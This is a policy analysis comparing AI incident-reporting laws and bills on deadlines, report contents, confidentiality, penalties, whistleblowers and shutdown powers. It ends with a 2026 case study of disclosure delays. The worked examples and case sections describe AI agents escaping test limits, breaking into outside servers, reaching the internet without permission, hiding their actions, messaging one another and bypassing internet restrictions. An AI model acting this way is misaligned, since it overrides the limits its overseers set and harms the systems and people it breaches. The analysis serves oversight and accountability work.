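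In this example, the choice of starting point matters more than the choice between a 24-hour and a 72-hour deadline, because the alert and the lawyers' decision are 64 hours apart and the two deadlines differ by only 48 hours. A 24-hour deadline that starts with the lawyers' decision expires on Tuesday at 14:00. A 72-hour deadline that starts with the alert expires on Monday at 22:00, 16 hours earlier. A law that sets a 24-hour deadline but lets companies start counting after legal review could therefore lead to slower reports than one that sets a 72-hour deadline starting with the alert.

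A 24-hour deadline also doesn't allow for a weekend's delay. If the clock started when the engineer confirmed the breakout, the developer was already 29 hours late when its lawyers reached a decision. Under a 72-hour deadline with the same start, it would still have had 19 hours to write and file the report.

The FRONTIER Act's clock would most likely start on Saturday at 09:00, because the engineer then had facts that justified a reasonable belief. The report would be due on Tuesday at 09:00. This assumes that reaching the outside server counts as loss of control. The clock could start earlier if someone read the alert on Friday night and it contained clear evidence, such as a record of the agent's commands on the other company's server. A vague warning from a system that raises dozens of false alarms a week would probably not be enough.

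Under Moran's bill, the report would be due on Saturday the 9th, or on Monday the 11th if the developer could show that it honestly doubted the engineer's finding until the lawyers met. California would require a report only if the breakout injured someone, and that report would be due on the 17th or the 19th, depending on how a court read "discovering".

### When the 24-hour exception applies

The exception for imminent danger has its own clock. Suppose the engineers in the example learn at 16:00 on Sunday that the outside server controls a hospital's infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients.

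California's 24 hours start when a developer discovers that a critical safety incident "poses an imminent risk". The developer learned of the danger on Sunday at 16:00, so its notice would be due on Monday at 16:00. Under the federal texts, the 24 hours start when the developer discovers an incident that poses such a risk. Read literally, those texts started the clock on Saturday at 09:00, when the developer discovered the incident, and the deadline passed on Sunday at 09:00, seven hours before anyone knew about the pumps. A court would probably avoid such a harsh result, but Congress could remove the doubt by using California's wording.

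Oddly, the FRONTIER Act also uses different tests to start its two deadlines. The ordinary 72 hours start when the developer has a reasonable belief, but the emergency 24 hours start when it "discovers" the incident. If a court decided that discovery meant the lawyers' conclusion on Monday at 14:00, the emergency notice would be due on Tuesday at 14:00, five hours after the ordinary report. The sponsors surely didn't intend that. Starting both deadlines from a reasonable belief would prevent it, provided that the 24-hour rule required a reasonable belief about the danger as well as the incident.

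It is also unclear whether the emergency notice replaces the ordinary report. The July text requires a report within 72 hours "except as provided in" the paragraph on imminent risk. A developer could read this to mean that it need not file another report on an incident it has reported to the police. A cautious company would file both the notice and the report, since they go to different authorities and the police are unlikely to study how the model failed.

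A more serious weakness of California's exception is that it applies only to critical safety incidents, and under SB 53 a loss of control isn't one until somebody has been hurt. In the hospital example, the 24-hour duty would not arise until the agent, which already had access to the pumps, had hurt a patient and threatened to hurt another. A developer that saw the danger earlier would presumably call the hospital anyway, but SB 53's reporting rule would not require it to notify anyone. California's 24-hour rule can apply before any harm has occurred only under the category for deceptive models.

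Moran's bill would require faster reports for any imminent or ongoing risk of "serious harm", a broader phrase that could include the collapse of a payment system. The Secretary of Commerce would set the number of hours and could choose 24, or fewer for the worst cases.

### What the first report must contain

The first report can be short. California's Office of Emergency Services must provide a way for developers to submit four pieces of information:

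- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model

The June draft and the FRONTIER Act also require the date, the reasons the incident qualifies as reportable, and whether it involved internal use. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary require more by regulation. Neither bill nor SB 53 requires the first report to explain the cause, count the people affected or describe a remedy.

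In the worked example, a developer could meet these requirements in three or four sentences. It would state that on Friday the 1st an agent in an internal hacking test reached another company's server, that engineers have stopped the agent, and that the developer considers the event a loss of control. It could add that it doesn't yet know whether the agent copied or changed any data. An engineer and a lawyer can write that in an hour. A 24-hour deadline for such a report is therefore much less demanding than a 24-hour deadline for a full investigation.

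The California and FRONTIER Act lists both require the date of the incident but not the date the developer discovered it. The deadline runs from discovery in California and from reasonable belief under the FRONTIER Act, so an official could not tell from the report whether it was on time. If the Philadelphia tip had been reportable, for example, a filing with only the July date would have looked two months late, even if the company had sent it the day after finding the problem. The Under Secretary could fix this by regulation, and California could add a line for the discovery date to its form.

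Moran's bill does require the date, or approximate period, of discovery. Its list is also longer in other ways. A developer would have to describe the incident, behavior or capability in detail and name any known or suspected attacker, method of attack, software vulnerability or failed safeguard. It would also have to describe the likely effects on national security or public safety. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives requires the information only "to the extent known at the time of submission" and directs the Secretary to design the rules so that companies can report promptly with incomplete facts.

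### How later reports correct the first one

A report that a company writes within a day will often contain mistakes. Engineers may believe on Saturday that an agent reached one server and find on Wednesday that it reached six. The laws and bills differ on whether the developer then has to correct its account:

| Law or bill | Later reports |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A developer that discovers more information "may file an amended report" |
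| June draft and FRONTIER Act | The reporting system must let a developer amend its report "as necessary" |
| Moran's bill | The developer must file supplemental reports as material information becomes available, including on the steps it is taking to reduce the risk |

California's wording makes the correction optional. A developer whose first report described one server could leave that report uncorrected after finding the other five, unless the new facts amounted to a separate incident. The phrase "as necessary" in the federal texts might require a developer to correct a report that has become wrong, or it might only describe what the reporting system has to allow.

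Optional corrections are less of a problem with a 15-day deadline, because the developer has had two weeks to find most of the facts. With a 24-hour deadline, the first report will contain little more than the fact that something happened, and nearly everything an official needs will come later. If a legislature shortened the deadline without requiring updates, officials would hear about incidents sooner but might never learn their causes. The EU Code requires further reports until the incident is resolved and a final report afterwards. Moran's bill is similar but sets no dates for the updates.

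Mandatory updates also make an early report less risky for the company. Engineers are reluctant to put an uncertain account in writing, especially if a regulator might later treat an error as a lie. A form that separates confirmed facts from suspicions and gives a date for the next update would reduce that reluctance at almost no cost to the government.

### What a company needs in order to comply

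In the worked example the developer would have missed a 24-hour deadline even though its monitoring worked. Eleven hours passed before anyone confirmed the alert, and another 53 before the lawyers reached a decision. A better-prepared company might handle the same Friday night like this:

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| Friday, 22:00 | The alert pages the engineer on call |
| 22:30 | The engineer confirms the breakout, saves the evidence and stops the agent |
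| 23:00 | The engineer calls an incident manager, who calls the lawyer on duty and an executive with authority to file |
| Saturday, 00:00 | They decide whether anyone is in imminent danger and, if so, notify the police and the server's owner |
| 09:00 | A second engineer checks the draft report against the logs |
| 12:00 | The company files |

This company files ten hours before the strictest deadline in the worked example, and it doesn't need to finish its investigation first.

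A developer first has to detect the incident. Its monitoring has to cover internal tests as well as public products, since agents can break out of a test long before release. The owner of the outside server might also notice the intrusion before the developer does and write to complain. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish a way for the public to contact them, and somebody would have to read those messages at weekends. If a complaint goes unread, it is unclear whether the clock has started, as with an unread alert.

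Good logs make it possible to confirm an alert in half an hour. The voluntary guidance that federal agencies issued in October recommends tamper-resistant logs, so that nobody, including an agent with access to the developer's systems, can quietly alter the record. According to Hoefer, the guidance also calls on developers to preserve evidence and reconstruct what their agents did. Engineers may have to do some of this before they shut an agent down, because stopping it can erase whatever it held in temporary memory. If the agent is still doing damage, they should stop it first, even if evidence is lost. The guidance also recommends a root-cause analysis, an after-action report and stronger controls before the system resumes operation. These take days or weeks, so the findings belong in later reports.

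Escalation means getting the facts to people who can decide what to do with them. An engineer should be able to call a lawyer at any hour without a manager's permission, and the company should agree in advance on a default for cases that remain unclear. It might decide to file a provisional report if nobody has ruled out a critical safety incident within 12 hours of the alert. A 24-hour notice under the FRONTIER Act goes to a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction, and the company should work out beforehand which agency that is in cases where, for example, the developer is in California and the server is in Ohio.

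The cost of staffing for a 24-hour deadline depends on whether someone must be awake at all times. A week has 168 hours, so keeping a trained person at a desk around the clock takes at least five people working 40-hour weeks for each role, before allowing for holidays and illness. An on-call rotation takes fewer, because people can sleep at home with a phone beside them. Companies that run large online services usually already keep engineers on call for outages, so they would mainly need to add lawyers and executives who can make a reporting decision at night. That is a small expense for a company with billions in revenue, but it could strain a 30-person start-up that has just trained its first frontier model, which the FRONTIER Act's deadlines would also cover.

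The bill does little to require such arrangements directly. A large frontier developer must explain in its framework how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and must give the Under Secretary a primary, secondary and tertiary contact. The primary contact handles official inquiries, but none of the three has to be available at night. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework or named contacts, although they face the same 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines.

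Companies also need a system that logs when an alert fired, who opened it, when an engineer confirmed the event and when the lawyers became involved. Without this record, a developer that acted promptly could struggle to prove it, and an official would have little besides the company's word for when the clock started.

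## Who receives the report, what stays confidential and what penalties apply

Developers can file the incident reports these laws require without informing the public. The reports go to a government office, which mostly keeps them confidential, whereas developers' safety frameworks and reports on new models are public.

Bills differ on which office receives the reports. A second House bill, which Moran wrote with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would require reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Their AI Kill Switch Act covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

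| Law or bill | Who receives an incident report |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); for an imminent danger to life, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security; for an imminent danger to life, a law enforcement agency |
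| Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act | The Secretary of Commerce |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office, part of the European Commission |

Members of the public can also report incidents to Cal OES. SB 53 requires the office to review every report from a developer but lets it choose whether to review reports from the public. If an AI agent broke into a company's server and the company reported it before the developer did, the office would have no duty to read the company's report.

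The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive the federal reports. California could therefore still learn of incidents even if the bill displaced the state's own reporting rule.

### What the public can learn

The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's Public Records Act, which lets anyone request government documents. The exemption also covers whistleblower reports and developers' summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies or the federal government. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

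California does not appear to have published anything about the incident reports it has received since January 2026. In August, the Cal OES web page that links to the reporting portal, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, gave no count or summary of them. Cal OES must begin issuing annual anonymized reports by January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' guide, *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. These go to the Legislature and the Governor, and Counsel Stack's copy of the statute bars Cal OES from including anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

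The first annual report may contain very little. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A count of zero would show only that no developer had reported an incident that met California's narrow definition. If there are incidents to describe, it will also be hard to keep the developers anonymous. Brookings estimates that SB 53's rules for large developers cover five to eight companies, so readers could identify the one responsible from a few details.

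Federal reports would be similarly hard to obtain. According to *HR9925*, a summary by the bill tracker PolicyRisk, the FRONTIER Act would create a confidential channel for incident reports and exempt independent assessors' reports from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal public records law. The summary does not mention a similar exemption for incident reports, so an agency might have to rely on FOIA's existing exemptions, such as the one for confidential business information, to withhold them. Moran's Incident Reporting Act is clearer, exempting everything a developer submits from federal and state disclosure laws.

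Moran's bill would require the Secretary to tell ten congressional leaders about a report within 48 hours if it presents an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. They are the party leaders in both chambers and the chairs of six committees, including the two intelligence committees. The Secretary would have 30 days to tell Congress about "any report submitted under paragraph (2)". The sponsors probably meant this to cover all other reports, but the nearest paragraph (2) concerns supplemental reports, so the bill, read literally, sets no deadline for telling Congress about an ordinary first report.

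There is good reason to keep an early report confidential, since it may describe a weakness that the developer has not yet repaired, and publishing it could help others exploit it. But secrecy also keeps the information from other developers whose models may fail in the same way. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to warn them before its annual report. Neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act requires a developer to notify the victim of an incident, although other laws, such as those on data breaches, may.

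### Penalties and who can sue

| Law or bill | Maximum civil penalty | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | California attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | New York attorney general |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | $1 million per violation per day | U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in |
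| Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act | $2 million, with each day of a continuing violation a separate offense | Secretary of Commerce, after a hearing; the U.S. attorney general can sue to collect |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

Governor Hochul's office announced the New York figures when she signed the law. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 had figures ten times as high, $10 million and $30 million, according to Brookings. The June federal draft had penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

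If a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion filed a report ten days late, California could seek up to $1 million, or 0.005% of the developer's revenue. The maximum would be $10 million under the FRONTIER Act and $20 million under Moran's bill. The EU's maximum for a company of that size is $600 million, although a fine close to that would be unlikely for a short delay.

California's penalty also gives a company that has missed its deadline little reason to file quickly. The $1 million limit applies to each violation, so unless a court treated each day as a new violation, the maximum would be the same whether the company filed the next day or a year later. A daily penalty gives the company a reason to file as soon as it notices the mistake. For the largest developers, though, the publicity from a lawsuit would probably matter more than any of the American fines.

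### Protection for companies that report

A company may hesitate to report an incident if the report could become evidence against it. SB 53 offers limited protection by exempting statements that were reasonable and made in good faith from its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer whose first report honestly understated the damage could probably rely on that exemption.

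Moran's bill would do much more to protect companies. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives bars the use of a report as evidence in any civil, criminal or administrative case against the company that filed it. The same protection covers material the company created solely to prepare the report, but not the underlying facts. If an AI agent damaged a hospital's systems, the hospital could not use the report in a lawsuit against the developer, but it could demand and use the developer's ordinary logs.

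The bill also bars federal, state and local governments from using a report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. But agencies may use a report to prevent or reduce a risk to national security or public safety, and to enforce the reporting duty. Nearly every reportable event under the bill involves one of those risks, so the exception could cover most of what a regulator would want to do, and a cautious company might not find the protection very reassuring.

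This kind of protection is worthwhile if it leads companies to report incidents that officials would otherwise not hear about. Its drawback is that when a report reveals negligence, prosecutors would have to prove the same facts with other evidence. The summary of the July FRONTIER Act from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no comparable protection for developers.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people outside a company's management who know that it has failed to report an incident. SB 53 protects those whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish such an employee, or use a contract to silence them, for disclosing either of the following:

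- that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk
- that the developer has violated SB 53

The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows one of these things. Large developers must also give such employees an internal channel for raising concerns anonymously. An employee who sues successfully over a violation of these protections can recover attorney's fees.

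The protection for disclosing a danger is valuable because it doesn't depend on the definition of a critical safety incident. A security engineer who reasonably believed that a theft of model weights created a substantial danger could tell the attorney general immediately, even if the company did not yet have to report it.

SB 53 protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It does not list Cal OES. An employee who used Cal OES's public portal might therefore have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of law but not necessarily those who report dangers that are legal. Writing to the attorney general is safer. The attorney general must begin publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports by January 1, 2027.

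The June federal draft also contained whistleblower protections, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted, but the sponsors left them out of the July FRONTIER Act. Critics objected that the bill would let any member of the public, including an employee, report an incident to the Under Secretary, but would not stop employers from firing employees who did. State laws could protect some employees, depending on where they worked. Congress could restore the June wording or pass protections separately. A package of AI proposals that Obernolte and Lieu introduced in April includes support for whistleblowers, according to Broadband Breakfast.

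### What an authority can do after a report

Under SB 53, Cal OES can review the reports it receives and forward them, and the attorney general can sue a developer that has broken the law. The statute does not authorize either of them to shut down a model. CalMatters reported that Governor Newsom has since promoted an AI "kill switch", but the state would need new legislation to create one.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce that power at the federal level. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The process has two stages:

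1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary can issue one after a preliminary determination. The developer must first receive notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. The order expires after 45 days.
2. **Final order.** This requires a written finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.

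Every order must state what the developer has to do to have it lifted. The developer can demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and then challenge it in federal court in Washington. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a willful violation would be a crime.

The threshold for suspension is much higher than for an emergency report. If an escaped agent gained control of the drug pumps of 20 hospital patients, the developer would have to notify a law enforcement agency within 24 hours, because a danger to even one person's life requires an emergency report. The Secretary could not suspend the model on that basis alone, because a danger to 20 people falls short of a catastrophic risk.

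Section 8 would also be the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models from public access, then lifted the controls at the end of the month. The FRONTIER Act would bar officials from using export controls that way in response to such a risk. It would also conflict with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. Penalties under that bill would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. To pass both bills, Congress would have to decide which department was in charge.

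Most incidents call for less drastic measures than a suspension. Officials may need to see the logs, find out whether other systems are affected and make the developer repair a faulty safeguard. Moran's Incident Reporting Act would let the Secretary of Commerce subpoena records and witnesses, investigate, and require "corrective action, including the production of omitted records". The July FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary no comparable power to investigate an incident. Trahan is still rewriting the bill, so this could change.

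European regulators already have more options. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can request documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market.

### Whether the offices could act within hours

SB 53 and the two Commerce bills set deadlines for developers to report incidents, but none sets a deadline for the receiving office to read a report. To act on a report overnight, an office needs someone on duty who can understand it, contact the people in danger and decide what to do.

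Cal OES is better prepared to handle incident reports than most agencies because it already runs a round-the-clock warning center for disasters. Its duty officers can contact a hospital or a power company at any hour, but they're unlikely to know whether an escaped AI agent could have copied itself to other servers. The office seems to be adding specialists. Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, has since joined Cal OES, according to Ziosi. But ten months after the law took effect, California had still not decided how to sort the information it receives.

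Under California's SB 53, a developer can send its most urgent notices to a local police department instead of Cal OES. The police can warn a victim quickly, but few departments could judge a developer's claim that it had contained an AI agent. The law does not require the police to forward the notice, so Cal OES might not learn of the incident until the ordinary report arrives, up to 15 days after discovery.

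The federal office that would receive reports under the FRONTIER Act does not exist yet, and the July text provides no money for it. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that the government's main technical experts on frontier models work at CAISI, the federal testing body, which has no regulatory authority. He argues that Congress should fund CAISI's expertise and leave licensing and enforcement to other officials. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for CAISI through fiscal year 2029, but Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

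A night desk would cost much less than that. Staffing it around the clock with one technical analyst and one duty officer takes about ten people. At $300,000 each, including benefits and overheads, they would cost $3 million a year. Recruiting the analysts would probably be harder than funding the desk, because frontier developers pay far more for the same skills.

Until those offices have such staff, the developer will have to do most of the work in the first few hours, because its engineers can stop a model and trace its actions faster than any agency can. Officials can still warn other possible victims and ask rival developers whether they have seen the same failure. Cal OES could also ask CAISI for technical help, since SB 53 already allows it to share incident reports with the federal government.

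## How companies disclosed the AI incidents of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed incidents involving their AI systems, most of them weeks or months after the event. American law appears to have required few if any of these disclosures, so the companies largely decided for themselves whom to tell and when. In one of its two best-documented cases, OpenAI told Hugging Face, the AI model-sharing platform, about an attack there on the same day that it linked the attack to its agents. In the other, it waited about four weeks to tell the Australian government about an intrusion that its own security team had already written up.

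### Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13, during tests of their hacking skills. On July 16 Hugging Face announced a security incident. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible, and on July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI described the next few days in a technical report on August 26. On July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by agents on OpenAI's own network. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved elsewhere, and they warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. After the companies compared their evidence, OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day that its agents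 were probably involved. It told the public on July 21.

That was quick, but OpenAI had seen earlier signs that its agents were escaping their limits. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's report dates three of them:

- **Around May 26.** An internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission.
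- **June 27.** A security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- **July 5.** Staff found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software server. They took the server offline and told its maker about the flaw the next day. The hacking tests resumed on July 7.

OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face on July 20. By then, some of its employees had known for almost eight weeks that agents were getting onto the internet without permission. OpenAI concedes that some of the earlier signals could have led to an earlier response. A reporting deadline could start when employees first learned of the unauthorized access or when OpenAI discovered the attack, depending on which event a law makes reportable.

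The details came out in stages. Hugging Face released a technical timeline on July 28, according to Willison (2026). OpenAI gave a presentation at the Black Hat security conference on August 5 and released its full report later, 37 days after linking its agents to the attack.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On June 19, Australian time, an unreleased OpenAI model gained unauthorized access to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, did not notice. OpenAI found the intrusion only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to review old training and testing runs.

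Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages:

| Date, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| June 19 | The model enters the Medicare statistics website |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the intrusion by this date |
| September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| September 11, 2:12 p.m. | Services Australia's staff find the email |
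| September 15 | They confirm the weakness in the website |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator have learned of the incident |

On September 15, Services Australia also told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, about the breach, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*. The public learned of it on September 24, when SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement.

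The email came 83 days after the intrusion. Some accounts date the intrusion to June 18, which is correct in American time, but counting from then to September 10, the email's Australian date, gives 84 days, one day too many.

OpenAI could have raised the intrusion sooner. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on September 1 but did not mention it, according to a Guardian Australia report relayed by Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. OpenAI later wrote to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, which Services Australia's staff checked once a day.

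OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, which covers software flaws that the company finds in other people's products, helps explain the choice of inbox. OpenAI prefers to write to the recipient's security address, which is a reasonable way to report a flaw that nobody has exploited. The email to Services Australia described the matter as a "security vulnerability", although OpenAI's model had already used the vulnerability to read internal files and create a new one. A busy official could easily have taken the email for a routine tip.

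The email also said that OpenAI had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials. But OpenAI's apology 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). On September 24, Marles said that the model's contacts with three other agencies' websites appeared "entirely normal", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported. Four days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had obtained configuration data from two of those agencies, though it found no sign that the agents had accessed individuals' records.

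Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the delay to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting the affected organizations, but had since learned that it was better to inform them "even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Services Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's email. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now notifies affected organizations immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

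### Incidents that outsiders revealed

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents made roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI's leaders learned of this weeks before the public did and did not disclose it while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

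Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published the story on September 4. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI also acknowledged its agents' intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after others had reported it.

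OpenAI said it had not disclosed the wiki posts because they were not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already described publicly. It had treated the attack on Hugging Face as a security breach and followed its usual procedure for one. But it considered the wiki posts an example of misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with a model's intended goals or instructions, and it had no set procedure for disclosing those. The people who ran the wiki might have seen the posts differently, since strangers' software had taken over their site.

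### Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI's September incident

Anthropic announced on July 30 that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. The tests dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In a separate case, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, which the company detected in late September.

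Meta disclosed an incident on August 5. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI as companies that reported incidents months after they happened. Around September 19, Google confirmed an incident from a May test.

OpenAI disclosed its next incident faster. On September 20, an agent in a training run got around OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and had published an account by September 25, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

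### How long discovery and reporting took

The total delay in each case is the time a company took to discover the incident plus the time it then took to tell those affected. Delays in the table are in calendar days. "Not established" means no reliable date is available for the calculation.

| Incident | Event to discovery | Discovery to telling those affected | Event to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
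| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 9 days from the start of the attack, 7 from its end | Same day | 5 days by Hugging Face, 10 by OpenAI |
| Medicare website (OpenAI) | At most 54 days | At least 29 days | 97 days |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Not established | Not established | Months |
| Three organizations (Anthropic) | Not established | Not established | 91 to 120 days for a breach in April |
| Police tip (Anthropic) | About two months | Days | Not established |
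| Meta | Not established | Not established | Months |
| Google | Not established | Not established | 111 to 141 days |
| September training run (OpenAI) | Not established | Not established | At most 5 days |

The figures for Anthropic and Google are ranges because only the month of each breach is available. A breach on April 1 would have become public after 120 days, and one on April 30 after 91 days.

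The Medicare figures give the longest possible discovery time and the shortest possible reporting time, because the government emails show only that OpenAI had documented the intrusion by August 12. If an engineer noticed it on August 5, for instance, discovery took 47 days and reporting took 36. The total would still be 83 days, but OpenAI's monitoring would look faster and its disclosure slower.

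In the three cases with usable discovery dates, discovery usually took longer than reporting. It accounted for almost all of the delay in the Hugging Face and police cases and up to 65% of it in the Medicare case. Three cases are too few to show a general pattern, and they may not be typical, partly because nobody can calculate a delay for an incident that a company has never discovered or disclosed.

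For Anthropic's three breaches and the Meta and Google incidents, the total delay between incident and disclosure isn't enough to tell whether the company was slow to detect the incident or slow to disclose it. If Google noticed its May incident in mid-September, its monitoring was weak but it disclosed the incident promptly. If it noticed in May, its monitoring worked but it withheld the incident for about four months. A company could resolve this by publishing the date it detected the incident.

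### What existing law required

In the September Reuters article *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) explained that no federal law required AI developers in general to disclose dangerous behavior by their models, though some older rules could apply in particular cases.

A Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires publicly traded companies to disclose cybersecurity incidents that are material, meaning important to investors. The deadline is four business days, counted from when the company decides that the incident is material. OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held when these incidents happened, so the rule did not apply to them. Google's parent company and Meta are publicly traded, but a test that went wrong would probably have to cause serious damage to matter to investors in companies that large.

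All 50 states also require companies to notify people when a data breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. In the Medicare case, OpenAI found no evidence that its model had accessed individual medical records. In the Hugging Face case, agents obtained limited internal data and copied private code, which would trigger a duty to notify only if the material included the kinds of personal information that state laws protect.

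California's SB 53 was the only state law on frontier models in force at the time. None of the incidents is known to have injured anyone, so the law could have applied only through its category for deceptive models. *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that an agent tried to hide its actions in the Hugging Face case, so OpenAI might have had to consider that category. But according to Pho, SB 53 did not cover the attack.

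OpenAI had made a firmer commitment in Europe, where it signed the EU Code of Practice. If the Hugging Face attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had five days from July 20 to tell the European Commission's AI Office. The attack may not have counted, because the agents breached another company's systems and most of them ran on a model OpenAI did not intend to release. These reports are confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI filed one. The Next Web points out that the wiki incident did not clearly fit any of the Code's categories.

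In the Medicare case, Australian law may not have required a report either. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* reports that the government set up a task force to examine whether OpenAI had broken any law, but that government sources told the broadcaster ABC this was unlikely. Australia is considering mandatory reporting for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and OpenAI told the parliamentary inquiry that it would welcome this.

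### What a deadline would have changed

The following table applies three reporting deadlines to OpenAI's incidents, assuming a law had required the company to report each incident. The 24-hour column is the most hypothetical because existing laws and bills apply that deadline only to imminent danger to life, which none of these incidents is known to have posed.

| When the clock starts | 24 hours | 72 hours | 15 days | What actually happened |
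|---|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26: staff see agents reach the internet | May 27 | May 29 | June 10 | The attack on Hugging Face began on July 11 |
| July 5: staff find that agents control an internal server | July 6 | July 8 | July 20 | The attack began on July 11 |
| July 20: OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | July 21 | July 23 | August 4 | OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21 |
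| August 12: OpenAI has documented the Medicare intrusion | August 13 | August 15 | August 27 | OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10 |
| September 20: the training incident, if discovered that day | September 21 | September 23 | October 5 | OpenAI published an account by September 25 |

Once OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack, none of these deadlines would have made it tell Hugging Face sooner. An official notice might have preceded the public announcement by a day at most.

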